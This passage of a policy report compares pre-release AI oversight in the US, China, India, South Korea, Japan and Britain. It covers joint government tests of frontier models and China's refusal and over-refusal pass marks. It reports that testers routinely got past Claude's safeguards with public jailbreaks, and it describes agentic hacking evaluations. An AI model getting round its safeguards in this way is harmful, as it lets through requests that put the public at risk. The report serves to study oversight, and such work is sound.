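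On 11 September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reporting permanent. The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) would require a company to notify the bureau every quarter of any covered training run or cluster, including those it planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send questions about training, security and red-team results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. After its last covered activity, the company would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing new to report.

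The burden on companies would have been small. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the new survey, roughly the work of two or three full-time employees. But the bureau acknowledged that the threshold of 10^26 operations exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so officials would have had early notice of the next generation of models but learned very little about those already in use.

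Some supporters of reporting wanted a stronger rule. The Future of Life Institute's submission, *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for* (Chaudhry, 2024), asked the bureau to expand the quarterly reports, open a confidential channel for workers at AI companies and set up a registry of large collections of chips.

The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election, and the bureau never issued a final rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a Georgetown University database of AI policies, still listed the rule as a proposal in 2026. Of the five steps from statement to result, the reporting duty had reached the second (instruction) and part of the fourth (practice), without the lasting rule that should have come between them.

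### The AI Safety Institute and the first joint tests

The government's pre-release tests depended on voluntary agreements. The Commerce Department founded the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) within NIST in November 2023 to help carry out the department's tasks under the order. Section 4.2 entitled the department to information about models but gave the institute no right to test them. The institute gained access in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let it examine their major new models before and after release.

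In their first published joint test, US AISI and UK AISI evaluated Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the company released on 22 October 2024. In their second, they evaluated OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two discussed their methods and findings. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers the same areas except safeguards.

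For many tasks, the testers ran the model as an agent, giving it a goal and software tools in a sealed-off computer environment. The model proposed a command, the system ran it and returned the result, and this repeated until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. In US AISI's hacking test of o1, the model had ten attempts at each of 40 public challenges, with up to 100 messages per attempt, and a challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. Specialists from the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency then read the transcripts to judge how realistic the challenges were.

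The table gives the main scores, with the best score among the older models tested for comparison in brackets.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US AISI) | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Hacking tasks at "apprentice" level (UK AISI) | 36% (29%) | 46% (46%) |
| Improving machine-learning programs (US AISI) | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering (UK AISI) | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
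| General reasoning (UK AISI) | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

Neither model was far ahead of its predecessors. The clearest advance was on the public hacking challenges, where o1 solved every challenge that any of the comparison models solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them could. In biology, Claude scored well below human experts on most multiple-choice questions about laboratory research, but with software tools it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences.

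Small differences in these scores mean little, because one extra success on 40 challenges adds 2.5 percentage points. The scores also seem to depend on how the institutes ran the tests. All four comparison models for o1 were also tested in the October exercise, where the best result at apprentice level was 36%. In December, one of them scored 46%, most likely because UK AISI had changed how it ran or scored the tasks. The public record also contains an error. NIST's summary gives o1's score at this level as 36%, while the technical report gives 46%, equal to the best comparison model.

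The most worrying result was that US AISI could get past Claude's safeguards in most cases with publicly available jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. UK AISI, which also used jailbreaks of its own, found that testers could "routinely" get past the safeguards. Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, called the findings on biology and safeguards alarming and argued that they showed the value of the institute's work.

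NIST describes the institutes' access only as "limited" and does not say how many days they had. The methods in its summaries need only black-box access. In their report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that users would probably find further ways to improve the model's performance and bypass its safeguards. For the o1 test, OpenAI supplied an early version that made mistakes when using tools and lacked some of the protections planned for release. The testers worked around the mistakes, but US AISI and UK AISI (2024) cautioned that a version better suited to tool use might score higher on many of the tests.

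Both companies received the findings before release, in time to act on them, but NIST's summaries mention no delay or change to either model as a result. Anthropic alone decided to release Claude, even though the testers had broken through its safeguards. That choice may have been defensible, because other companies' models had the same weakness and Claude still trailed human experts in most of the biology tests. For o1, OpenAI applied its own rule that it could deploy only models it rated "medium" risk or lower after adding protections (OpenAI, 2024). The institutes offered no verdict, and in both technical reports they caution readers not to treat the results as a sign that a model is safe or appropriate for release. The public saw the results on Claude four weeks after its release and those on o1 after 13 days.

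### Counting what agencies did

Researchers at Stanford University kept the most detailed public record of whether agencies followed the order. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* divides the order into 150 requirements and gives the status of each, based on public information. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, put the number of requirements at "over 100".

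After 90 days, Stanford HAI (2024) called the order's implementation a success and praised a level of openness "not seen for prior AI-related EOs". In a later analysis, it called for more openness wherever security allowed, so that the public could hold agencies to account. The researchers last updated the task statuses on 18 June 2024, so they never graded the tasks due at 270 days, in late July, which included NIST's red-teaming guidelines.

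The later GAO review that gives the figure of over 100 was meant to describe the AI requirements agencies then faced and the bodies overseeing them, so it doesn't fill the gap. On agencies' own use of AI, Stanford RegLab found that 19 of the 24 largest agencies had published their compliance plans on time.

These findings suggest that much of the bureaucracy followed the president's orders, but they can't show that anyone was safer. Boak reported that by late January 2024, nine agencies had completed their assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure such as the electric grid. The assessments met a requirement, but the grid is no better protected until someone fixes the problems they found. The Commerce Department also sent out its survey on time, but almost no model in use exceeded the survey's threshold. Showing that this work reduced harm would require at least one case in which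 a report or test led a company or agency to remove a danger. The public record of the survey and the two joint tests contains no such case, though one could exist without the public knowing because the survey answers were confidential.

### The case for and against the order

Supporters could point to the speed of the work and to information that the government previously had no right to demand. Reports have some value even if the government cannot block a model's release, because officials who know that a more dangerous model is coming can warn hospitals, strengthen defences or ask Congress for a law. The Commerce Department argued more narrowly in its proposed rule that makers of aircraft, satellites and security software were beginning to build AI into their products, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and whether enemies could steal or misuse them.

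Critics doubted that the Defense Production Act allowed the government to collect test results from software companies. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a January 2025 brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, argued that presidents had properly used the Act to secure physical goods in a crisis, from minerals during the Korean War to ventilators in the pandemic, whereas collecting test results did not increase the supply of anything. Mehra feared a precedent for regulating AI without Congress. The brief criticized presidents of both parties, also faulting President Trump for using the Act to keep meat-processing plants open in 2020.

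The objection has some force against the permanent quarterly reports, which looked more like regulation than a study of industry. It is weaker against the original survey, because the Act explicitly lets the president collect information to assess American industry, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had long used that power to survey other sectors. Mehra also linked the reporting duty to aims such as labelling AI-generated content and preventing discrimination, but those appear in the order's opening sections. Section 4.2 itself dealt with training security, stolen weights, biological weapons and hacking, which are much closer to national defence.

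Trump's own objection was economic and political. In Executive Order 14179 of 23 January 2025, reproduced by CustomsMobile, he described existing AI policies as "barriers to American AI innovation" and called for systems free from "ideological bias". His complaint was about Biden's whole programme, which covered far more than section 4.2, including civil rights, labour and competition. For section 4.2 itself, the word "barrier" is hard to reconcile with an estimated 5,000 hours of paperwork a year shared among some of the world's richest companies.

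### What lapsed and what survived

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. This ended the instruction to collect reports from developers, along with any unfinished tasks that had no other legal basis. It also removed the order that the proposed reporting rule was meant to carry out. The Commerce Department had expected the rule to cover more companies as the technology advanced, so the reporting duty ended before it had applied to many models.

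Revoking Biden's order did not automatically undo the work agencies had done under it. In Order 14179, Trump told his advisers to review all of that work, according to the text on CounselStack, and agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The Defense Production Act remained law, so a later administration could survey developers again without new legislation, provided the Act's powers to collect information were still in force. California lawmakers adopted the order's figure of 10^26 operations for Senate Bill 53 later that year.

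The testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in place because they had never depended on section 4.2. US AISI also remained, though the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The compulsory part of Biden's system had ended, but government testing continued for as long as the companies agreed to it.

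## Pre-release rules in China, India, South Korea and Japan

Biden's order made developers report on their largest models but gave no official the power to stop a release, which China's system already allowed. Since 15 August 2023, companies in China have had to assess many generative AI services and file them with the government before offering them to the public. India asked for something similar in 2024 but dropped the idea within two weeks. Japan passed a law in 2025 that relies on companies' cooperation, and South Korea has had a legal safety duty for the very largest models since January 2026.

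### Which services China's rules cover

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures on generative AI with six other agencies in July 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. A company that trains a model for research, or uses one only internally, does not have to file anything. The Measures can therefore cover a modest chatbot app but not a far stronger model that only its developer's staff can use.

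The duty to assess and file applies only to public services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, that includes most public chatbots. Providers must also respect "core socialist values" and avoid generating content the authorities prohibit, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) explains.

A company that wants to launch a chatbot goes through four main steps:

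1. **Assessment.** The company tests its training data, model and safeguards, or hires an outside evaluator to do so, and writes a report.
2. **Application.** It submits the report to the CAC's office in its province.
3. **Review.** Officials examine the application and can run tests of their own. If they are satisfied, the CAC completes the filing at national level.
4. **Publication.** The CAC announces the service, and the company must show users the model's name and filing number.

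The company must also file its algorithms with the central CAC. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "dual filing" for this combination. An app that only calls a model someone else has already filed needs a simpler registration with the local office.

The Measures call this process filing, but it works much like a licence because a covered service needs a filing number before it can lawfully open to the public. Officials penalise breaches under existing cybersecurity and data laws where those laws provide a suitable penalty. Otherwise, the Measures let officials warn the company, order it to fix the problem and, if it refuses or the case is serious, suspend the service, according to the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*.

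The register grew from 64 services in December 2023 to 302 a year later (Cui, 2025, *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*). By 31 October 2026 it had 1,245, plus 955 of the simpler registrations, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest filing notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). ABC Color cautions that these figures are not counts of models or companies. The notice lists only successful filings, so outsiders can't tell how often the review stops a service or forces a company to change it.

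Companies used to complain of long waits, but in February 2026 Beijing officials announced that one-to-one guidance had cut the city's average filing time to two months (*The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). That is still far longer than the few days that UK AISI and Apollo Research had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, although paperwork probably takes up much of the two months.

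China has since extended the approach to AI companions. Providers of services that imitate human interaction must submit a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*.

### The pass marks

A committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards published the first detailed test in February 2024. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* reproduces it in English. A national standard, GB/T 45654, replaced the test on 1 November 2025 and kept the main pass marks for a model's answers. The T means the standard is formally a recommendation, but its introduction states that it supports the filing system, so a company that wants a filing number has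 good reason to meet it.

CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the 2025 figures:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of 31 listed risks |
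| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | It refuses no more than 5% |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

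The third test prevents a company from passing simply by having its model refuse all sensitive questions. The model has to answer questions on subjects that include China's political system, history and national heroes, as well as gender, age and health. The first test also requires its answers to be acceptable.

The standard applies its 90% pass mark to the model's raw output, before any filtering, so a model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. Users of the finished product should see fewer unacceptable answers, because providers must also screen what people type and have staff monitor the service.

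A more serious weakness is that each company builds its own question bank. The standard requires monthly updates and a minimum number of questions for each risk, but a company could still choose questions its model handles well. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek were among the firms that helped draft the standard, and they file services under it. Companies often help write standards because they know the technology best, but their involvement makes the officials' own tests more important, and the CAC does not publish those test results.

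### What the Chinese tests look for

The 31 risks fall into five groups. The first has eight, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. The second covers nine kinds of discrimination. The other three are commercial violations such as stealing trade secrets, violations of people's rights such as defamation, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

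The standard requires at least 50 questions on each risk in the first two groups, which cover political content, other prohibited content and discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the other risks. That makes at least 850 questions for the first two groups and at least 280 for the rest. The 500 questions that a model should refuse have to cover only the first two groups.

The standard's 31 risks do not include a model's ability to hack, help make a biological weapon or escape human control. An answer that explained how to make a nerve agent would probably fail as a danger to national security or a promotion of terrorism. But if the model refuses, the standard gives the assessor no reason to try a helpful-only version or a jailbreak. The standard also has no equivalent of US AISI's hacking challenges. Its cybersecurity provisions mostly protect the model itself, for example from hidden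 backdoors and malicious inputs.

The general provisions of the 2024 version told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. They set no tests for these risks, and the 2025 standard has no such section. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a government-backed standards committee published in September 2025, discusses loss of control and misuse of weapons knowledge in more depth, but it is guidance and has no pass marks.

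### Critics and defenders of the Chinese system

Critics see the filing system mainly as an extension of censorship. According to CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, the standards reflect the leadership's concern that AI tools may produce content the Communist Party finds objectionable. CSET also doubts that companies racing to release new models will follow the stricter requirements, and criticises the standards body for becoming less open. For example, the authorities issued the 2025 standard in April but didn't put it online until the end of June.

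The question counts show that the critics are right about the priorities, and there is also some evidence for their doubts about compliance. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, the CAC dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed over six million pieces of illegal content, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree. Those 14,000 products are more than six times the number of services and apps with a filing or registration. Many companies may be ignoring the rules, the authorities may be looking hard for those that do, or both.

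The CAC presents filing as a way to encourage both innovation and orderly use. Defenders can point out that generative AI had more than 700 million users in China by the end of June 2026, so a check before launch hasn't prevented mass adoption. The system also protects users in ways that have little to do with politics. Companies must get people's consent before training on their personal information, let users opt out of having their conversations used for training, and give parents a way to limit children's use.

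The best argument for the system is probably that it already works at scale. Officials have years of practice examining AI services before release and can already hold one back. If they wanted to test for hacking or biological risks, they could add those tests to an existing process, which most governments would have to build from nothing. Even with those tests, the system would have a large gap, because the Measures apply to services offered to the public in China. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek also publish open-weight models, and the Measures give little control over how those models are used abroad.

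### India's two-week permission rule

On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent large online platforms an advisory that was, on paper, stricter than anything in Biden's order. It told them to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering users in India AI models that were unreliable or still being tested, to label the output of such models as possibly unreliable, and to report within 15 days what they had done. The advisory came about a week after Google's Gemini angered officials with its answer to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist.

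The ministry did not say which tests would make a model reliable or how a company should apply for permission. Since every large language model makes mistakes, the advisory could have applied to all of them. Founders and investors protested, and lawyers questioned whether the ministry had the legal power to demand permission. On 4 March, the junior minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar said the advisory was aimed at large platforms, not start-ups. On 15 March, the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement but kept the labelling requirement.

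Little protection was lost, because without a test officials would have had no basis for telling a safe model from a dangerous one and could easily have used the power to block models whose answers embarrassed them.

The India AI Governance Guidelines, which the ministry published in November 2025, are voluntary, and one of their seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint". The guidelines conclude that existing laws on information technology, data protection and consumer rights could deal with many of the risks, and that India does not need a separate AI law for now. They propose a group to coordinate ministries, a national database of AI incidents, and a larger role for India's AI Safety Institute in research and testing. A developer can follow Indian policy without showing a model to anyone before release. The New Delhi Declaration, which India obtained as summit host in February 2026,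 did not change that.

### South Korea's duty for the largest models

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires transparency for generative AI, risk management for "high-impact" AI in sensitive fields, and safety for the most powerful systems. Officials called the safety requirement the world's first legal safety duty for frontier AI, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. That claim is doubtful, because the European Union's duties for the most capable models had applied since August 2025 and California's since the beginning of January.

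The government introduced the safety duty in case highly advanced AI escapes control, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *22일 세계 첫 ‘AI 기본법’ 전면 시행…‘미완의 출발’*. A company whose system falls under the duty must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. A September 2025 draft of the detailed rules included a seven-day deadline for reports after serious incidents, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*.

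Some of this work has to happen before release, because a system's life cycle begins before its launch. But the company chooses the tests, and the Act doesn't require it to wait for the ministry's approval.

According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the duty applies only if a system used more than 10^26 operations in training, relies on state-of-the-art technology and could have a broad impact on fundamental rights. When the Act took effect, the ministry believed that no model in the world qualified. Biden's reporting rule used the same computing threshold and had the same problem. The Korean rule is narrower, because a company above the threshold can argue that its system fails one of the other two conditions.

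The rules on high-impact AI cover fields such as energy, health care, hiring, loans and transport. To decide whether a system counts as high-impact, the ministry also considers how serious the risk is and whether a person makes the final decision. An official told Kyunghyang Shinmun that a hiring tool would not count if it only recommended candidates and the personnel department decided. Under this reading, a company could avoid the duties by having an employee approve whatever the software suggests.

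Under the Act, the ministry first orders a company to correct a breach and can fine it only if it ignores the order. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000). For at least the first year, the ministry is also generally holding off on investigations and fines, except in cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations, according to the International Trade Administration. The fine would be trivial for a developer that can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations, so the Act's force depends mostly on publicity and on companies' wish to stay on good terms with the government.

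In the Act's first eight months, companies mainly struggled to work out whether and how it applied to them. By September 2026 the ministry's help desk had received 461 online questions, including 212 about transparency and 117 about what counts as high-impact AI, according to Cho (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. Only about ten companies had formally asked the ministry to confirm whether their product was high-impact, according to Seoul Shinmun's *[단독] 생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다* (2026). These figures show that companies are paying attention, but they don't measure whether any product became safer.

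The lawyer Kang Ji-won described a possible loophole in the Act at a seminar in November (reported in Kim (2026), *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). A bank that builds its own AI to screen loan applications offers its customers loans, not AI, so it might argue that it does not "provide" AI under the Act. Applicants might then never learn that AI had screened them, and so have no reason to challenge the result. At the same event, Jung Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service said that the Act deals too little with compensation for victims and liability for harm caused by AI agents. Jung also warned against adding rules before studying their costs and benefits.

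When the ministry published its draft decree in November 2025, before the Act took effect, civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry voices feared it would make Korean AI less competitive, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025). So far the groups' description fits the frontier duty better than the industry's fear does, because the duty applies to no known model and so is unlikely to have burdened anyone.

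On 3 August 2026, Kim Sung-won and nine other members of South Korea's National Assembly proposed letting the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. This could cover dangerous models that the compute threshold misses. The proposal was one of nine amendment bills in about six weeks, according to Ahn (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. The government has been more cautious about new rules. In September, as leading American developers called for a slowdown, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said that South Korea needed responsible development and was in no position to slow down. His ministry is revising its guidelines on high-impact AI.

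### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. Its main purpose is to encourage AI research and use. It set up an AI Strategy Headquarters under the prime minister and told it to draw up a national plan. Companies that develop or use AI must cooperate with government policy, but the Act sets no fines for those that don't.

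Japan's government can investigate when AI harms people's rights, and then give companies guidance and advice. Before release, developers can use the evaluation and red-teaming guides of the Japan AI Safety Institute, which the government founded in February 2024, but no law requires it. The government reasons that existing laws already punish many of the harms, and that Japan, which has lagged behind in using AI, would lose more from strict rules than it would gain.

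The Cabinet adopted its first national plan under the Act in December 2025. The plan aims to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, and also calls for a stronger safety institute. In January 2026, after people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people, the Cabinet Office asked X, the platform on which Grok runs, to improve its safeguards. The minister in charge, Kimi Onoda, said that the government would consider legal measures if X did not. The request concerned a product already on the market, and its effect depended on X's willingness to comply or its fear of a stricter law.

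### How the four systems compare

| Country | Who must act before release | What they test | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Providers of public services that could shape opinion | 31 risks, mainly prohibited content and discrimination | No filing number, so no lawful launch; officials can suspend a service already open |
| India | No one under an AI-specific rule | Whatever companies choose | No penalty specific to AI models |
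| South Korea | Developers whose system meets all three conditions; none did in January 2026 | Risks that the company identifies | An order to correct the breach, then a fine of up to 30 million won; mostly on hold in the first year |
| Japan | No one, though companies must cooperate with policy | Whatever companies choose, with official guides | Guidance and advice |

To see the difference, suppose a developer has trained a chatbot with slightly fewer than 10^26 operations. It is polite, refuses political provocations and answers accurately about Chinese history, but with the right software tools it can break into a hospital's computers. In China it would probably pass the standard tests and get its filing number, because the tests don't cover hacking. In South Korea it would fall below the threshold for the safety duty. In India and Japan its developer could release it without any test.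 If the chatbot could not hack but sometimes insulted China's national heroes, it would have trouble only in China.

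## Laws promised in the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Britain, Canada, Australia and other governments agreed with leading developers that governments should have a role in testing new models before and after release. All three have also proposed binding rules. In early December 2026, Britain and Australia still had no law on frontier models, and Canada's bill had died in Parliament almost two years earlier.

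### Britain tests models without a law

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute in the same month as the Bletchley summit. Greg Clark, who then chaired the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, described the Bletchley deal as an agreement that developers "would submit new models" to the institute. But according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, his committee reported in May 2024 that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release. The committee wanted the next government to name those developers publicly. Ministers could do little more, because no law required companies to hand over their models.

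Access improved later that year, when the institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 jointly with its American counterpart. In 2025 it became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release. Its budget is roughly eight times that of its American counterpart, which gets about $10 million a year, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. In May 2026, according to Westminster Brief, a minister told MPs that UK AISI was one of the only labs in the world that had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, but this was no longer true by September.

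### The promised bill

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation" for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* quotes Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after Labour won, as saying the party would put the voluntary codes for frontier AI "on a statutory footing" and make developers release their safety data.

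Within a fortnight of taking office, the new government pulled an AI bill at the last minute from the King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's programme, and gave no reason, according to GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer*. The speech still included a commitment similar to the manifesto's, as Rough notes, but no bill to carry it out. In February 2025, the Guardian reported that ministers were delaying the bill to align with the new Trump administration. By June they wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright, and it was not expected before 2026.

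By spring 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was arguing that UK AISI needed no extra statutory powers because the government could regulate quickly if things went wrong, according to *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern* (Hersey, 2026). Parliament can pass a law within days in an emergency, but that would be too late if people had already copied a dangerous open-weight model.

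In April, an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan answered that "the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). That approach makes sense for software that screens job applicants, but Labour's promise was about the few powerful models whose dangerous abilities exist before anyone misuses them.

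The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers new powers to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harm from illegal AI-generated content. They had not used these powers by mid-October, according to Rough.

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. He gave Narayan a seat at Cabinet meetings, abolished the technology department and moved UK AISI to the Cabinet Office. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganisations, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. Losing staff would weaken UK AISI, which has no legal powers and relies on its expertise to persuade companies to cooperate.

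### The White House asks to test first

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for approved organisations only. It did not let UK AISI test the model beforehand. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. British officials told the Financial Times they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies.

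Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, played down the loss in a letter to a parliamentary committee. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes him as writing that Anthropic had not given the model to any organisation outside the United States, and that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until the US government had reviewed them (CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official said that Washington wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before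 American partners received the models. "They're American companies," the official said, adding that the policy applied to every new frontier model (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*).

The security argument has some merit. An Anthropic executive told MPs in October that Mythos was finding tens of thousands of vulnerabilities a month. A government would reasonably want to repair its own systems before anyone else, even an ally, can use such a model to search for flaws. The White House also asked only to go first. But outside testers often get only a few days with a model before its launch, so UK AISI may get no time if it has to wait for the Americans to finish.

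The request may not explain what happened with Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reported that it did, but Anthropic's only explanation was that the model was available to a set of American organisations.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). LBC, also citing the Telegraph, reported that Narayan had lobbied for the change.

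The dispute showed that UK AISI's access depends on the US government's goodwill as well as the companies'. A British law could help if an American developer was reluctant to share a model but wanted to keep its British customers. It would help much less if the US government had told the developer not to share the model, because the developer would have to defy one government or the other and has far more to lose at home. In June, the United States had temporarily barred foreign users from Mythos 5 and another Anthropic model, Fable 5.

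The dispute also tested Narayan's warning in August that Britain could legislate if its voluntary testing agreements stopped protecting the public. Within weeks, UK AISI lost access to one of the most capable models, and Narayan responded with diplomacy. The diplomacy seems to have worked, but nothing prevents the White House from making the same request again.

At Labour's party conference that autumn, Narayan explained his reluctance to legislate. He argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was overstating the law.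 A developer that trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks a lawsuit from the owners, but that is not the same as a ban. Narayan's argument also doesn't apply to imported models. British hospitals and banks can use a model trained in California or Hangzhou even if training it in Britain would have been illegal.

### The parliamentary committee's ten gaps

On 13 October, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic about the safety concerns that had led them to leave. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026)).

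OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon told the MPs that the company had scrapped the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because "it didn't refuse enough" and its alignment had not progressed enough (LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*). This is a rare public example of a company withholding a model over safety, and it supports the case for the voluntary system. But OpenAI both set the standard and judged whether the model met it. The committee also heard that other companies use different thresholds.

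The committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November, called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from UK AISI. The table pairs the ten gaps the committee identified with its main proposals, as summarised in Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

| Gap | What the committee wants |
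|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harms and levels of risk | Ministers decide, with technical evidence from UK AISI |
| No legal power to access models | Developers of designated high-risk systems give independent evaluators meaningful access |
| No independent check on safety claims | The regulator can require one |
| Weak controls on training, testing and use inside companies | The regulator can pause high-risk training and testing |
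| No required safety evidence before release | Developers back up their safety claims, and independent experts examine the assessment |
| No duty to report incidents | Developers must report incidents and near misses |
| No power to stop a release | The regulator can delay or prohibit deployment, or suspend a service |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Britain pursues international cooperation on high-risk releases |
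| Poor routes to compensation | The law makes clear who in the supply chain is liable |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Staff get protected channels for raising concerns |

The proposals on access, evidence and stopping a release depend on one another. Suppose a developer wants to launch a model that can plan an attack on a hospital's computers. Today, the developer alone decides whether to launch it. Under the committee's scheme, the developer would have to show why it believes the model is safe, and independent evaluators would get enough access to check. If they found that the safeguards didn't work, the regulator could prohibit the launch until the developer fixed them. A material change to the model's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment.

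There are good reasons to keep the regulator separate from UK AISI. Companies might share less with testers who could also punish them, and UK AISI would still need the companies' cooperation for research that no law requires. But Britain has relatively few people who can test a frontier model, so a separate regulator would have to compete with UK AISI for them or rely on UK AISI's judgement.

The scheme would also have limited reach. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee itself notes that most of the firms developing the most advanced models are headquartered in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. The Committee is particularly worried about Chinese open-weight models. A British regulator could stop a company from selling one in Britain but could do little about copies already downloaded.

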